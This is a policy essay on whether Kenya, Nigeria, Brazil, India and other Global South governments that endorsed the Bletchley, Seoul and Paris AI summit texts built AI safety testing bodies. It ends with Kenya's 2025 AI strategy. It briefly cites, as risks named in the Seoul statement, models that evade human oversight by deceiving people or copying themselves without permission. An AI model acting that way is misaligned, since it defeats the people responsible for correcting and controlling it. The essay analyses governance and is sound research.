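# Whether Global South signatures on AI summit declarations produced domestic safety institutions

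## What the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts asked of the countries that signed

Governments met at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris between November 2023 and February 2025 to discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi in 2026. At each of the first three, a large group of governments endorsed a joint text. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed the first, the Bletchley Declaration, and most of them also endorsed the later two. These eight countries belong to the Global South, a political label for developing and emerging economies. People disagree about whether it includes China, Türkiye or the Gulf states.

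The question, three years on, is whether the eight governments have public bodies with the mandate, money and staff to test AI systems, or only strategies and more statements. The answer depends partly on what they agreed to do, which was less than the word "signatory" might suggest.

### The three summits

The UK government convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, mainly to discuss "frontier AI". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, plus some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. A model that met the general-purpose definition in 2023 would not meet it now. The governments were particularly worried that people might misuse such models, above all in cybersecurity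 and biotechnology, and that models might escape human control because they do not do what their makers intended.

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and widened the agenda beyond safety to include "innovation" and "inclusivity". Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

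France and India co-chaired the third summit, which they called the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Paris Statement reduced safety to a paragraph and is mostly about jobs, energy, open models and the digital divide. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the UK refused to sign. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a UK spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

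The three texts are non-binding political statements, not treaties. No parliament ratified them, and they contain no penalty, reporting duty or deadline for domestic action. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that governments and companies at the first two summits agreed in broad terms to address the risks but avoided binding rules. The Paris signatories also referred to the "voluntary commitments" of Bletchley and Seoul, in the English text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published.

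"Signing" overstates what governments did at Bletchley. The official list of endorsing governments appears under the words "The countries represented were", which suggests that a government endorsed the declaration by attending. If so, endorsement required about as little as an international commitment can, and there is little reason to read much into any one country's name on the list.

### Who endorsed what

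The table below is based on the official lists and covers the eight governments. The last column covers two documents from a smaller group of countries, and these two documents matter more than the other three.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris Statement (2025) | Bletchley safety-testing paper and Seoul Statement of Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
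| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Brazil and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil is missing from the statement's opening paragraph and from the list of signatories that the UK government released the same day with its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). The press release notes that Chinese representatives attended and joined the discussions, but it does not mention Brazil. The Philippines endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts but not the Paris one.

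Six of the eight countries signed all three texts. Ranking them by how many they signed would be a mistake, because the Paris Statement asks so little on safety that the Philippines gave up nothing in that area by not signing it.

### What the governments agreed to do

Most of the Bletchley Declaration consists of statements that the governments affirm, recognise, welcome or note, for example that AI should be safe and human-centric, that its risks cross borders, and that other international forums are doing good work. A government can take no further action and still be consistent with these statements.

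The part about future work is a two-point agenda near the end. The first point is scientific: the countries would identify the risks they share and build up evidence about them. The second point is the one that reaches into domestic policy. The countries would build "respective risk-based policies", meaning policies that are stricter where the danger is greater. Under that heading they put

- more transparency from the private companies that develop frontier AI,
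- "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing (an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves),
- "relevant public sector capability and scientific research".

They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

The only phrase in the Bletchley Declaration that could support an obligation, even a moral one, to set up a testing body is "relevant public sector capability". It comes directly after the tools for safety testing, and capability does require people in some office. But "relevant" leaves the kind and amount of capability open, and the declaration adds that governments' approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Three officials in a communications ministry who follow the research would arguably be enough. The declaration also places the heavier responsibility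 for testing on the companies that build the models. The signatories "welcome" policies that could help the poorer countries at the summit strengthen their AI capacity, but nobody offered to pay for any.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement has more detail, and the detail cuts both ways.

In the second safety paragraph of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions. This includes models that people only deploy or use there, so it applies to Kenya or Chile as much as to the United States. In the next, narrower sentence, they recognised an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. Their examples were models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human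 oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Seven of the governments at issue here endorsed the statement, but in May 2024 none of their countries had a company developing frontier models, so they had nothing to evaluate under the sentence on evaluations.

In a later paragraph, the ministers planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing, "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". In these texts, this is the closest any of the eight came to endorsing the idea of a safety institute. The wording does not commit a country to having one, since a data protection office or a university laboratory could be an "other relevant institution". The ministers also recognised that testing methods need to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which seems written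 with countries outside the usual circle in mind. By that standard, a Kenyan or Indonesian team that tests how models behave in local languages would be doing useful work, even without a frontier developer nearby.

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers describe themselves as "committed" four times, all in the sections on innovation and inclusivity, which cover access to AI resources for small firms and researchers, AI education, and support for the technology's progress. In the safety section, they recognise, acknowledge, affirm, plan and aim. The main claim in the UK press release was nonetheless that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The closest the statement comes to a deadline is the governments' hope to develop proposals on risk thresholds (the points at which a model's dangers would become severe without safeguards) before the summit in France. That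 was a task for the group and had no bearing on what any one government would build at home.

The Paris statement asked very little of its signatories. On safety, they commended the first two summits and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention evaluations or safety institutes. It does announce one new institution, a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", to support shared work on data, models, auditing, computing power and talent. Four of the eight governments, Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and India, were among its nine founding members, according to a footnote in the text that the Élysée released. But the platform is an international development project that might fund audits among many other things, not a domestic body that tests AI systems.

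### The documents that the eight did not sign

The commitments closest to a promise to build a testing institute are in separate papers, which a smaller group agreed to alongside the main texts.

On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest public money in their own capacity to test models and study their safety. They accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They would exchange staff, work towards shared testing methods, and share results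 with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.

Six months later, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met in Seoul and agreed the Seoul Declaration, which is separate from the ministers' statement issued the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, records their support for efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), added practical detail on sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations jointly. It also announced an ambition to link the institutes in an international network, which Kenya later joined.

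The annex contains the nearest thing to an official definition of an AI safety institute, which it describes as a public or government-backed institution that facilitates safety research, testing "and/or" guidance for AI systems available commercially or publicly. Because of the "and/or", an office that only writes guidance documents could call itself a safety institute. A stricter and more useful definition is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

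No Global South government was a party to either document, unless one counts Singapore, which few people would. *Safety Testing* refers to the eight only indirectly. The participants said they would look to support the development of testing capabilities "with developing country partners", as appropriate. They also noted that governments remain responsible for protecting their own citizens from models deployed on their territory. This leaves a country like Nigeria in a somewhat uncomfortable position, because it is responsible for protecting its citizens from foreign models but was outside the group that planned to test them, and the terms of any help were unspecified.

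The documents do not show why the eight countries were not in the group. Having frontier developers can't have been a requirement, since Australia and Singapore were members. The organisers may have picked governments they regarded as close partners with some technical capacity, or perhaps some of the eight could have joined and preferred not to. The difference matters for how one judges the absentees, because a government's absence is evidence of its priorities only if it turned down a seat.

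The pattern holds for the most recent text of this kind, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed it on 9 November 2026, including Sierra Leone and Bahrain but none of the eight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the call remained open to new endorsements.

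### What would count as keeping the promise

Suppose one of the eight has no testing body at all by the end of 2026. Has it gone back on its word?

The eight governments never promised to set up an institute. The ten countries and the EU went further, but only to "plan" and "support" one. The lack of an institute in, say, Nigeria or Chile is therefore not proof that the signature was insincere, as some critics claim. Such insincerity is usually called decoupling, where a government adopts an international norm on paper but leaves practice at home unchanged. A government can only decouple from a norm it has adopted, and these governments had not adopted a norm of setting up an AI safety institute.

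Whether a government has followed the Bletchley agenda depends on what else it has done. If it has written policies that deal with AI risks in some graduated way, funded some research, and given a few officials time to understand the subject, it can fairly claim to have done what it resolved to do. If it has done none of this in three years, it has fallen short of a very loose text, and "national circumstances" does little to excuse that.

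This standard is so easy to meet that a national AI strategy with a chapter on risk would probably pass. If we find that a country "complied", we still know almost nothing about whether anyone in its government could test a model, or would notice if a widely used one were dangerous. For that we need a second measure, based on what a government has built, and failing it does not breach anything the government signed.

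### Four marks of a working institution

A working safety institution, in the sense that matters for this comparison, has four marks:

- A formal mandate. A law, a decree or a cabinet decision gives a named body the job of testing AI systems and studying their risks. A minister's speech announcing the intention does not count.
- A budget, meaning money that the government has actually allotted to that body. Sums in a strategy document for "AI" in general don't show that anyone can spend them on testing.
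- Technical staff who can run an evaluation themselves. A committee of senior officials on loan from six ministries may be a good idea, but it can't do this.
- Published evaluations, that is, results on particular AI systems that outsiders can read.

The fourth mark is the most demanding and the easiest to object to. A government might test models for its security services and keep the results secret for good reasons, and so fail the mark despite doing real work. The mark is still worth keeping because, without publications, outsiders have very little evidence for telling a working testing body from one that exists only in name.

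None of the marks sets a minimum size. A team of ten with a modest grant, publishing tests of how a popular chatbot handles medical questions in Hausa, would meet all four. The marks also don't show whether a body does any good, or whether a poorer country should want one. A government could reasonably decide that a stronger data protection regulator would protect its citizens better, and it would score zero on these marks.

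The UK AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of a body that passes. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted the launch of the UK institute and its American counterpart among the summit's major tangible outcomes. In *Safety Testing*, the UK government gave its new institute the mandate to build public sector capability to test AI systems and research their safety. Its first milestone was an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

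That paper alone would have earned the institute one mark out of four, and many announcements of new public bodies never get further. But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the UK government had funded and begun to staff earlier in 2023, before any country had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It went on to publish results from its tests of leading companies' models. By February 2025, when the UK refused to sign the Paris text, the institute had all four marks.

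## Three answers: signing was symbolic, signing was a start, or institutes are the wrong measure

There are three possible explanations for why the eight countries have few working safety institutions. The signatures may have been only symbolic. They may have been an early step in a process that takes longer than three years. Or the governments may be handling AI risks through other bodies, in which case counting safety institutes is a poor way to judge them. All three explanations draw on older research into how governments take up international ideas, most of it unrelated to AI.

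### Signing was symbolic

One explanation is that signing was symbolic. Endorsing a summit text takes a minister's trip and a press release, and nobody checks afterwards what the government does at home. As soon as it signs, the government appears on a list of modern states that take the new technology seriously. A testing body would cost money every year and add little to that status. So a government that mainly wants status will stop at the signature, and even one with better intentions will face little pressure to go further.

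In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) explained decoupling with a thought experiment about the discovery of an unknown society on an island. They argued that the island would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census, an advanced constitution and a plan for economic development. These would come from existing models, which other states regard as proper and many international organisations are ready to explain, and not from the islanders' own history.

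The islanders would have much more trouble making these things work. Meyer and colleagues point out that it is easier to create a ministry of education than to build schools. When setting up an organisation is too difficult, officials plan to do it later, and when even planning is too difficult, they put the principle into a general statement of values. When plans fail, officials make new ones. Meyer and colleagues expected some cynicism on the island, but thought it would mainly lead to another round of planning and reform.

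On this view, governments would issue many statements on AI, then a strategy, then a revised strategy, but employ hardly anyone who can test AI systems. This could happen without anyone lying, since the official who drafts the strategy may believe all of it.

The step about status is the weakest. According to *The World Polity and Political Culture*, from the same school of sociology, conformity can also bring material rewards, since countries that look modern may get aid, loans and credit more easily. That is plausible for adopting a constitution or setting up a central bank, but signing the Bletchley Declaration probably hasn't helped any country get a loan.

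Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested the idea of decoupling on human rights treaties, where the data are much better. They suspected that governments often ratify these treaties as "window dressing". Guatemala, for instance, had ratified all six main UN treaties by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

To see whether Guatemala was typical, they studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state in each year on a five-point scale for how far the government murdered, tortured, abducted or imprisoned people for political reasons. They based the scores mainly on the US State Department's annual reports, with Amnesty International's as a second source. They then counted how many of the six treaties the state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations had members there. Their statistical model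 also accounted for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression, so that it compared states that were otherwise roughly alike.

States that had ratified more treaties treated their people no better, and in the main model they treated them somewhat worse. The same was true for five of the six treaties taken separately. For the sixth, on racial discrimination, the effect was too small to tell apart from zero. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this "radical decoupling" and suggest that some governments answer critics by pointing to ratification as evidence of good behaviour. By contrast, states with more links to international organisations repressed their people less in every version of the model.

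The finding that ratifiers got worse is fragile. The estimated effect shrank by half and lost statistical significance when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between individual years. They also couldn't tell whether ratifying made some governments more brutal or failed to stop governments that were already becoming so. Their other result, that there was no sign of ratification helping, is sturdier.

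The six treaties were binding, and UN committees monitored them. The AI summit texts have neither feature, so a gap between what governments sign and what they do should be at least as common. The idea of a shield applies poorly to the summits, though, because a government that tortures people has reasons to continue, while hardly any government has a reason to avoid finding out how a chatbot behaves. The lack of a testing body looks more like neglect than a hidden policy. The milder version, that the signatures changed nothing, is therefore the one worth testing on the eight countries.

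Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, come close to saying that signing AI declarations was symbolic. The two, who write from Fudan University in Shanghai, remark that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is not difficult. In their view, real inclusion would mean that these countries could evaluate models, regulate what public bodies buy, build their own datasets and get computing power. But they don't accuse governments of insincerity. They treat capability as the main cause of what governments do and think that intentions operate within the limits it sets. They argue that many states choose among foreign frameworks while depending on foreign technology and being short of capital and institutions.

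This difference points to the most serious objection to the symbolic answer, which is that an outsider can't tell whether a government without an institute never meant to build one or couldn't afford to. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui combine these explanations when they write that many governments ratify without the will or the capability to comply. The symbolic answer therefore fits cynical and poor governments equally well, so we learn little about either from it.

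A defender can reply that the signature was symbolic if nothing followed from it, whatever the minister intended. That reply works, but it means "symbolic" is no longer a criticism of the government. It also leaves open whether money or training from outside would have changed the outcome.

The symbolic answer also risks being impossible to disprove. If a government does open an institute, a sceptic can call it a larger symbolic gesture with no real work behind it. The fourth mark, published evaluations, helps because a competent evaluation of a particular model is hard to fake. Anyone who holds the symbolic answer should accept a series of such evaluations as evidence against it.

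### Signing was a start

The more hopeful answer, that signing was a start, rests on the observation that governments assign people to a new international idea well before they fund it. A ministry sends an official to a summit, and that official takes on the subject. Someone has to draft the national strategy and attend the follow-up meetings. After a year or two, a handful of people have jobs tied to the subject, and they can use the declaration their minister endorsed to ask for posts and money. Finance ministries tend to agree last, once other countries have made such spending look normal. On this view, the lack of an institute in 2026 is roughly what one should expect, and the strategies that a sceptic dismisses are the step before funding.

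Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, supply the theory. A norm, in their sense, is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. They divide its life into three stages:

- Emergence. Campaigners and officials who believe in the norm try to persuade a first group of states.
- Cascade. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow quickly, often without any pressure at home. Their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves.
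- Internalization. The norm becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it, and professionals and civil servants apply it out of training and habit.

Their main example is votes for women. After the Seneca Falls convention in 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage. About forty-eight more did in the twenty years after 1930. In 1851, three years after the convention, there would have been no adoptions to report.

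They also cite a study by Peter Haas that is closer to the present question. Ecologists who wanted to clean up the Mediterranean persuaded governments to create new agencies for the job and staff them with like-minded ecologists. The hopeful answer depends on officials bringing about institutions in a similar way. Even Meyer and colleagues offer it some support. When UNESCO's statisticians in Paris collected school enrolment figures in the 1950s, they chose, for convenience, a format of six years of primary school followed by two three-year stages of secondary school. In later decades many countries reorganized their schools to match, generally without asking whether the pattern suited them.

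But the norm that a state should be able to test AI models is still in the emergence stage. Finnemore and Sikkink think a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states, or around 64 today, have adopted a norm. None of the summit texts reached that number, and far fewer governments agreed to the papers that supported safety institutes.

In that stage, according to Finnemore and Sikkink, little changes in a country without a significant domestic movement supporting the norm. So the theory explains why progress would be slow, but it also implies that a signature alone would achieve almost nothing in a country where nobody was campaigning. Many norms never reach a cascade. Which states adopt a norm also matters, since some are critical to its purpose. The United States is plainly critical for frontier AI, and it refused to sign in Paris. The norm could still spread, as the norm against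 landmines did although the United States stayed out of the treaty, but the refusal makes this harder.

Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, argues that an unenforced promise can create domestic pressure on a government to keep it, at least when the promise is a treaty. She agrees with the sceptics that governments rarely punish one another for breaking human rights treaties. But she thinks that by focusing on relations between states, they miss the effects inside the countries that ratify. A ratified treaty can put a subject on the national agenda, give courts something to apply, and give people a reason to organise. Simmons writes that treaties "serve notice" that governments are accountable. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture without foreseeing that later governments would use it against him.

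*Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) argues that these effects should be strongest in countries whose political future is unsettled. People organise when they have something to gain and some chance of getting it. In a stable democracy they already have most of the rights in question, and in a stable autocracy they have no realistic hope of winning them.

She also ran an experiment on whether the public cares about such commitments. Between 2005 and 2011 she asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. The results suggest that people who know about a legal commitment hold their government to it.

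All this concerns ratified treaties, and the summit declarations were never ratified. Nobody can take a government to court over the Bletchley Declaration. Ratification also usually brings a debate in parliament, and the summit texts had none, so they lack much of a treaty's effect on the agenda. The remaining possibility is that campaigners will quote the text at the government that endorsed it.

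The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a good precedent for that. It was not a treaty either, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe presumably expected it to have few consequences for them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas, who argues that activists used this empty commitment to bring about political change. Their own finding that links to international organisations help fits the same pattern, although in their account these links help whether or not a government has ratified anything. Campaigners and the spread of the idea would then deserve most of the credit, and the individual signature only a little.

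Still, the activists who used the Helsinki text had their freedom at stake. People in Nairobi or Santiago seem less likely to demand model evaluations, because a testing body would benefit each person only slightly, and people usually don't organise for such small benefits.

Before the Paris summit, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, called for AI safety institutes in the Global South. They are young advocates from the organisation Encode, from countries including India, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya. They wanted a feasibility study within six months and plans to set up institutes within two years. If signatures help domestic advocates press their governments, as Simmons describes, one would expect people like these to cite the Bletchley text to their own ministers, but they addressed their demands to governments of the Global North and left the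 duties of Global South governments to a later report.

People could claim for decades that signing was a start, so the claim is useful only if it specifies what signs of progress should appear along the way. These could include an official whose job is AI safety, a small budget line, or a first test that local staff ran with outside help. A country with little money can't build a finished institute in three years, but it should be able to show at least one of these signs.

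### Institutes are the wrong measure

A third group of writers would object to using safety institutes as the measure. Taken together, they argue that a government should deal first with the harms that reach its own people. In most of the Global South, these are mainly problems such as scams, biased systems, lost jobs, misuse of personal data and products that work badly in local languages, rather than the dangers that worried the governments at Bletchley, such as biological weapons or models that escape human control. Data protection offices and consumer regulators already have legal powers over some of these problems, while a new institute would start with none, so a country with few specialists should place them in the existing bodies. If all this is right, counting safety institutes measures how closely a country's approach to AI resembles Britain's.

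Acharya's (2004) concept of localization, from *How Ideas Spread*, gives this argument theoretical support. He criticises earlier research for treating international norms as good and local resistance to them as backward. In his account, people in the receiving country or region select the parts of a foreign idea that fit their own beliefs, reshape or "prune" the rest, and attach the result to institutions they already have. He takes the pattern from the early history of Southeast Asia, whose rulers borrowed Indian ideas about authority because these made their own kingship more legitimate, and had no interest in ideas that might replace it.

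Acharya's modern cases come from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), of which Indonesia and the Philippines are founding members. In the early 1990s ASEAN considered "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe. Its members adapted the idea, formalised security talks among themselves and anchored a new security institution for the wider region. Later in the decade they considered "flexible engagement", which would have loosened their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. This attempt failed, leaving only some weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how well local leaders could rework each idea to fit their existing beliefs, and to whether it strengthened their existing institutions.

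Applied to AI, this suggests that governments would keep the parts of the Bletchley agenda that give existing ministries and regulators more to do. They would talk less about catastrophic risk, or drop it, and instead take up concerns with local support, such as the safety of children online.

Writers from these regions do describe AI safety in such terms. Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is the transcript of a panel the Washington think tank held eight days after the Paris summit. Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, wanted a definition broad enough to include control over local data, jobs in tourism and call centres, and the absence of Creole and Indigenous languages from training data. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking about Oceania, objected that the AI safety movement worries about future systems while data centres use up water and power now. Maia Levy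 Daniel said that Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, find a similar emphasis in the strategy that the African Union released in July 2024. ("Global Majority" is their term for most of what others call the Global South.) The strategy sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

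- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and pressure on water supplies,
- system-level risks, such as bias, discrimination and failures of data protection,
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI,
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of native knowledge.

As Okolo and Raji describe them, none of the four is about people using a model to build a weapon or losing control of a model. Okolo also chaired the Brookings panel, so the two sources overlap, but the African Union's categories are its own.

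The panel was less united than this suggests. Grace Chege, who spoke about Africa, defined AI safety as research and action to prevent harm to society from *frontier* systems, including present risks that could grow, which is close to the Bletchley definition. Jam Kraprayoon, who spoke about Southeast Asia, worried that advanced models would help criminals, including the scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia where hundreds of thousands of people work. He asked for more evaluation of frontier models, involving experts from the region, and for safeguards that also work in less widely used languages. Podar and colleagues argue directly for institutes. They compare weak regulation in one region to a hole in a bucket, because harms like cyberattacks cross borders.

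The disagreement matters because outsiders can easily end up claiming that "the Global South has other priorities" on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Cai and Guan list localization among the ways poorer countries can gain room for manoeuvre, and they also warn against "Southern romanticism", by which they mean stressing developing countries' right to be heard while ignoring how much those countries differ in ability and interests.

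A harder problem is that what is called localization can actually be decoupling. Almost any national strategy mentions fairness, jobs and local languages, so if mentioning them counts as adapting the norm, almost every government would succeed. Levy Daniel's remarks give some grounds for this worry. Most of the Latin American bills she discussed ask for risk evaluations and transparency, but in generic terms, with no detail on how to carry them out.

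Acharya's work contains a decent reply. He judged whether ASEAN had localized an idea by whether its goals and institutions changed, and "flexible engagement" mostly failed that test. The same test works for AI. If a government says its data protection office handles AI risks, that office should have opened cases about AI systems, ordered changes, or hired someone who understands AI.

Local priorities and testing also conflict less than they seem to. A body can meet the four marks whichever risks it studies. A regulator that acts on complaints about stolen data may never need to test a model, but one that wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in Tagalog needs someone to run the tests. Several of the harms these writers care about most can likewise be found only by testing. So the argument is persuasive against demanding that Kenya copy the British institute's research on biological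 weapons, but much weaker against demanding that somebody in Kenya be able to evaluate a model.

### Four questions that separate the answers

All three answers are compatible with a shortage of safety institutes, so counting institutes can't distinguish between them. But they lead to different expectations on four questions, one of which concerns the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"). The Network launched in November 2024 and has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

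| Question | If signing was symbolic | If signing was a start | If institutes are the wrong measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any body meet the four marks? | No. At most there is a mandate on paper | Perhaps not yet, but bodies gain marks over time, with publications last | Perhaps not, but regulators are acting on AI systems |
| Does membership of the Network add capacity? | No. A seat is one more signature | Yes. Members gain skills, methods and joint tests that similar non-members lack | Only where the work covers local languages and harms |
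| Would the bodies exist without the signatures? | Yes. Similar countries that never signed have built about as much | No, or only later. Officials and campaigners used the summit texts to get them | Mostly yes. They grew out of local laws and local problems |
| Is the limit will or means? | Will. Governments with money to spare spend it elsewhere | Means. Outside money and training lead to working bodies | Neither, mainly. Governments act on AI risks, but on different ones |

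Judged by the four marks, a body with a mandate but no budget is hard to classify, because it fits both the view that signing was symbolic and the view that it was a start. The two can be told apart only over time. If a body had a decree but no staff in 2024, and this is still true in 2026, that is evidence that signing was symbolic.

Kenya's seat in the Network allows a test of what membership does, though one country is weak evidence for any general claim. To support the view that signing was a start, Kenyan officials would need to have gained the ability to do something at home that they couldn't do before. Attending meetings or being named on a joint report would not be enough.

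Whether the bodies would exist without the summits is the hardest of the four questions to settle, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Bletchley in 2023. Comparing signatories with countries that didn't sign helps. The documents that set up each body also help, although a reference to the summits in a preamble is weak evidence because it takes as little effort as signing did.

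People disagree within the camps, as well as between them, about whether governments lack the will or the means to set up institutes, as the case of Cai and Guan shows. One way to approach the question is to look at what a government already spends on AI. If it subsidises data centres and start-ups but does not pay five people to test models, lack of money is not the problem, or not the only problem. A government that funds neither may simply be poor, and the more useful evidence is what it did when a foreign partner offered to pay.

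## Kenya at home: a planned safety institute and a stalled AI bill

Kenya's government included a planned safety institute in its national AI strategy of March 2025, sixteen months after the Bletchley summit. Since then a senator has proposed an AI regulator, the cabinet has formed a committee on AI, and the ICT ministry has drafted a national policy. By December 2026, as far as the public record shows, none of this had produced a body that tests AI systems.

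### The institute in the strategy

The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy published the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) with financial support from the EU and the German government. The strategy is mostly an economic plan. The ministry wants Kenya to lead the region in AI research and commercial products, and most of its flagship projects concern broadband, data centres, start-ups and training.

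The safety institute is project 5.2.3, and the whole entry reads "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The ministry did not explain what the institute would do, who would run it or when it should open. The two projects listed before it give some idea of its purpose. One is to write Kenyan ethical and safety standards for AI, and the other is to apply them through safety audits and "conformity assessment", or checking whether a product meets a standard. An institute could carry out such audits, but the ministry didn't assign them to it.

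Several other projects have a numerical target or a deadline. The ministry wants three AI-capable data centres and a semiconductor factory within five years, online tools and cloud credits for 500 start-ups, and lessons in AI investing for at least 1,000 potential investors. Some of these targets, especially the semiconductor factory, are hard to take seriously, but anyone can check later whether the ministry met them. The institute has only an implied deadline, the end of the strategy in 2030, so on a generous reading it isn't late yet.

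The ministry's performance indicator for this group of projects is also odd. It counts the ethical and safety standards, policies and regulations that Kenya adopts. Opening the institute and testing models would not count, so the ministry could issue four standards, never open the institute, and report success. Officials who have to report against this indicator have a reason to write documents first.

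Several people the ministry interviewed, from government and development agencies, thought Kenya needed platforms for testing AI. They also wanted someone to define AI safety for the Global South. Respondents to an online survey, mostly from universities, civil society and business, expressed strong demand for independent bodies to oversee and evaluate AI projects. A testing body therefore had some support in Kenya, at least among people who already follow the subject.

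Kenyans worried about different things than the governments at Bletchley did. The ministry lists eight main concerns, including lost jobs, the digital divide, foreign companies' use of Kenyan data, discrimination, and the energy that data centres consume. None of the eight is about weapons or losing control of a model. Elsewhere the ministry warns of automated cyberattacks, which were also on the Bletchley list, and of disinformation and unauthorised surveillance. This looks like localization in Acharya's sense.

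The ministry mentions the Bletchley Declaration twice in the strategy, both times as background, and never says that Kenya endorsed it. In a passage on world politics, it cites the declaration as an example of countries working together on AI. In a passage on foreign law, it describes the UK's approach, credits the 2023 summit with advancing the creation of AI safety institutes, and summarises the declaration as a call to identify risks and base policy on them.

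The ministry makes one indirect reference to the summits, citing Kenya's "participation and ratification of global events and issues on AI" as evidence of political will. Kenya ratified none of the summit texts, but the word may be careless, since nobody edited the document closely and the printed table on skills still contains a note to "expand this definition". The sentence is still a small piece of evidence for the symbolic answer, because the government presents taking part in international events as an achievement in itself.

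The two passages fit poorly with the view that signing was a first step, because officials had an obvious opportunity in this strategy to use the declaration to argue for posts and money. They knew that the summit had encouraged other countries to set up safety institutes, so the idea for project 5.2.3 may well have come from there. But they could have read about those institutes even if Kenya had signed nothing.

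Defenders of the third answer, that institutes are the wrong measure, would look at Kenya's existing regulators. The strategy cites the Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers automated decisions about people, and a draft code of practice for AI that the Kenya Bureau of Standards released in April 2024. It has much less on enforcement. The ministry spends about a page on what foreign regulators have done about AI, such as Italy's temporary block on OpenAI's use of personal data and South Korea's fine on the same company, but it gives no Kenyan case. Its example of the data protection office's work with AI is a chatbot that answers the public's questions about data protection. When the ministry's consultants sorted the interested parties by interest and influence, they rated the regulators' interest in the strategy as low. The regulators may have handled AI cases by March 2025 that the ministry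 left out.

### KSh 152 billion

The strategy gives no total cost and no budget for the institute. A figure for the whole strategy appeared five months later. According to CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, the government allocated KSh 152 billion (about $1.19 billion) to carry out the strategy by 2030, half of it for infrastructure. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, took the figure from an ITWeb Africa news story.

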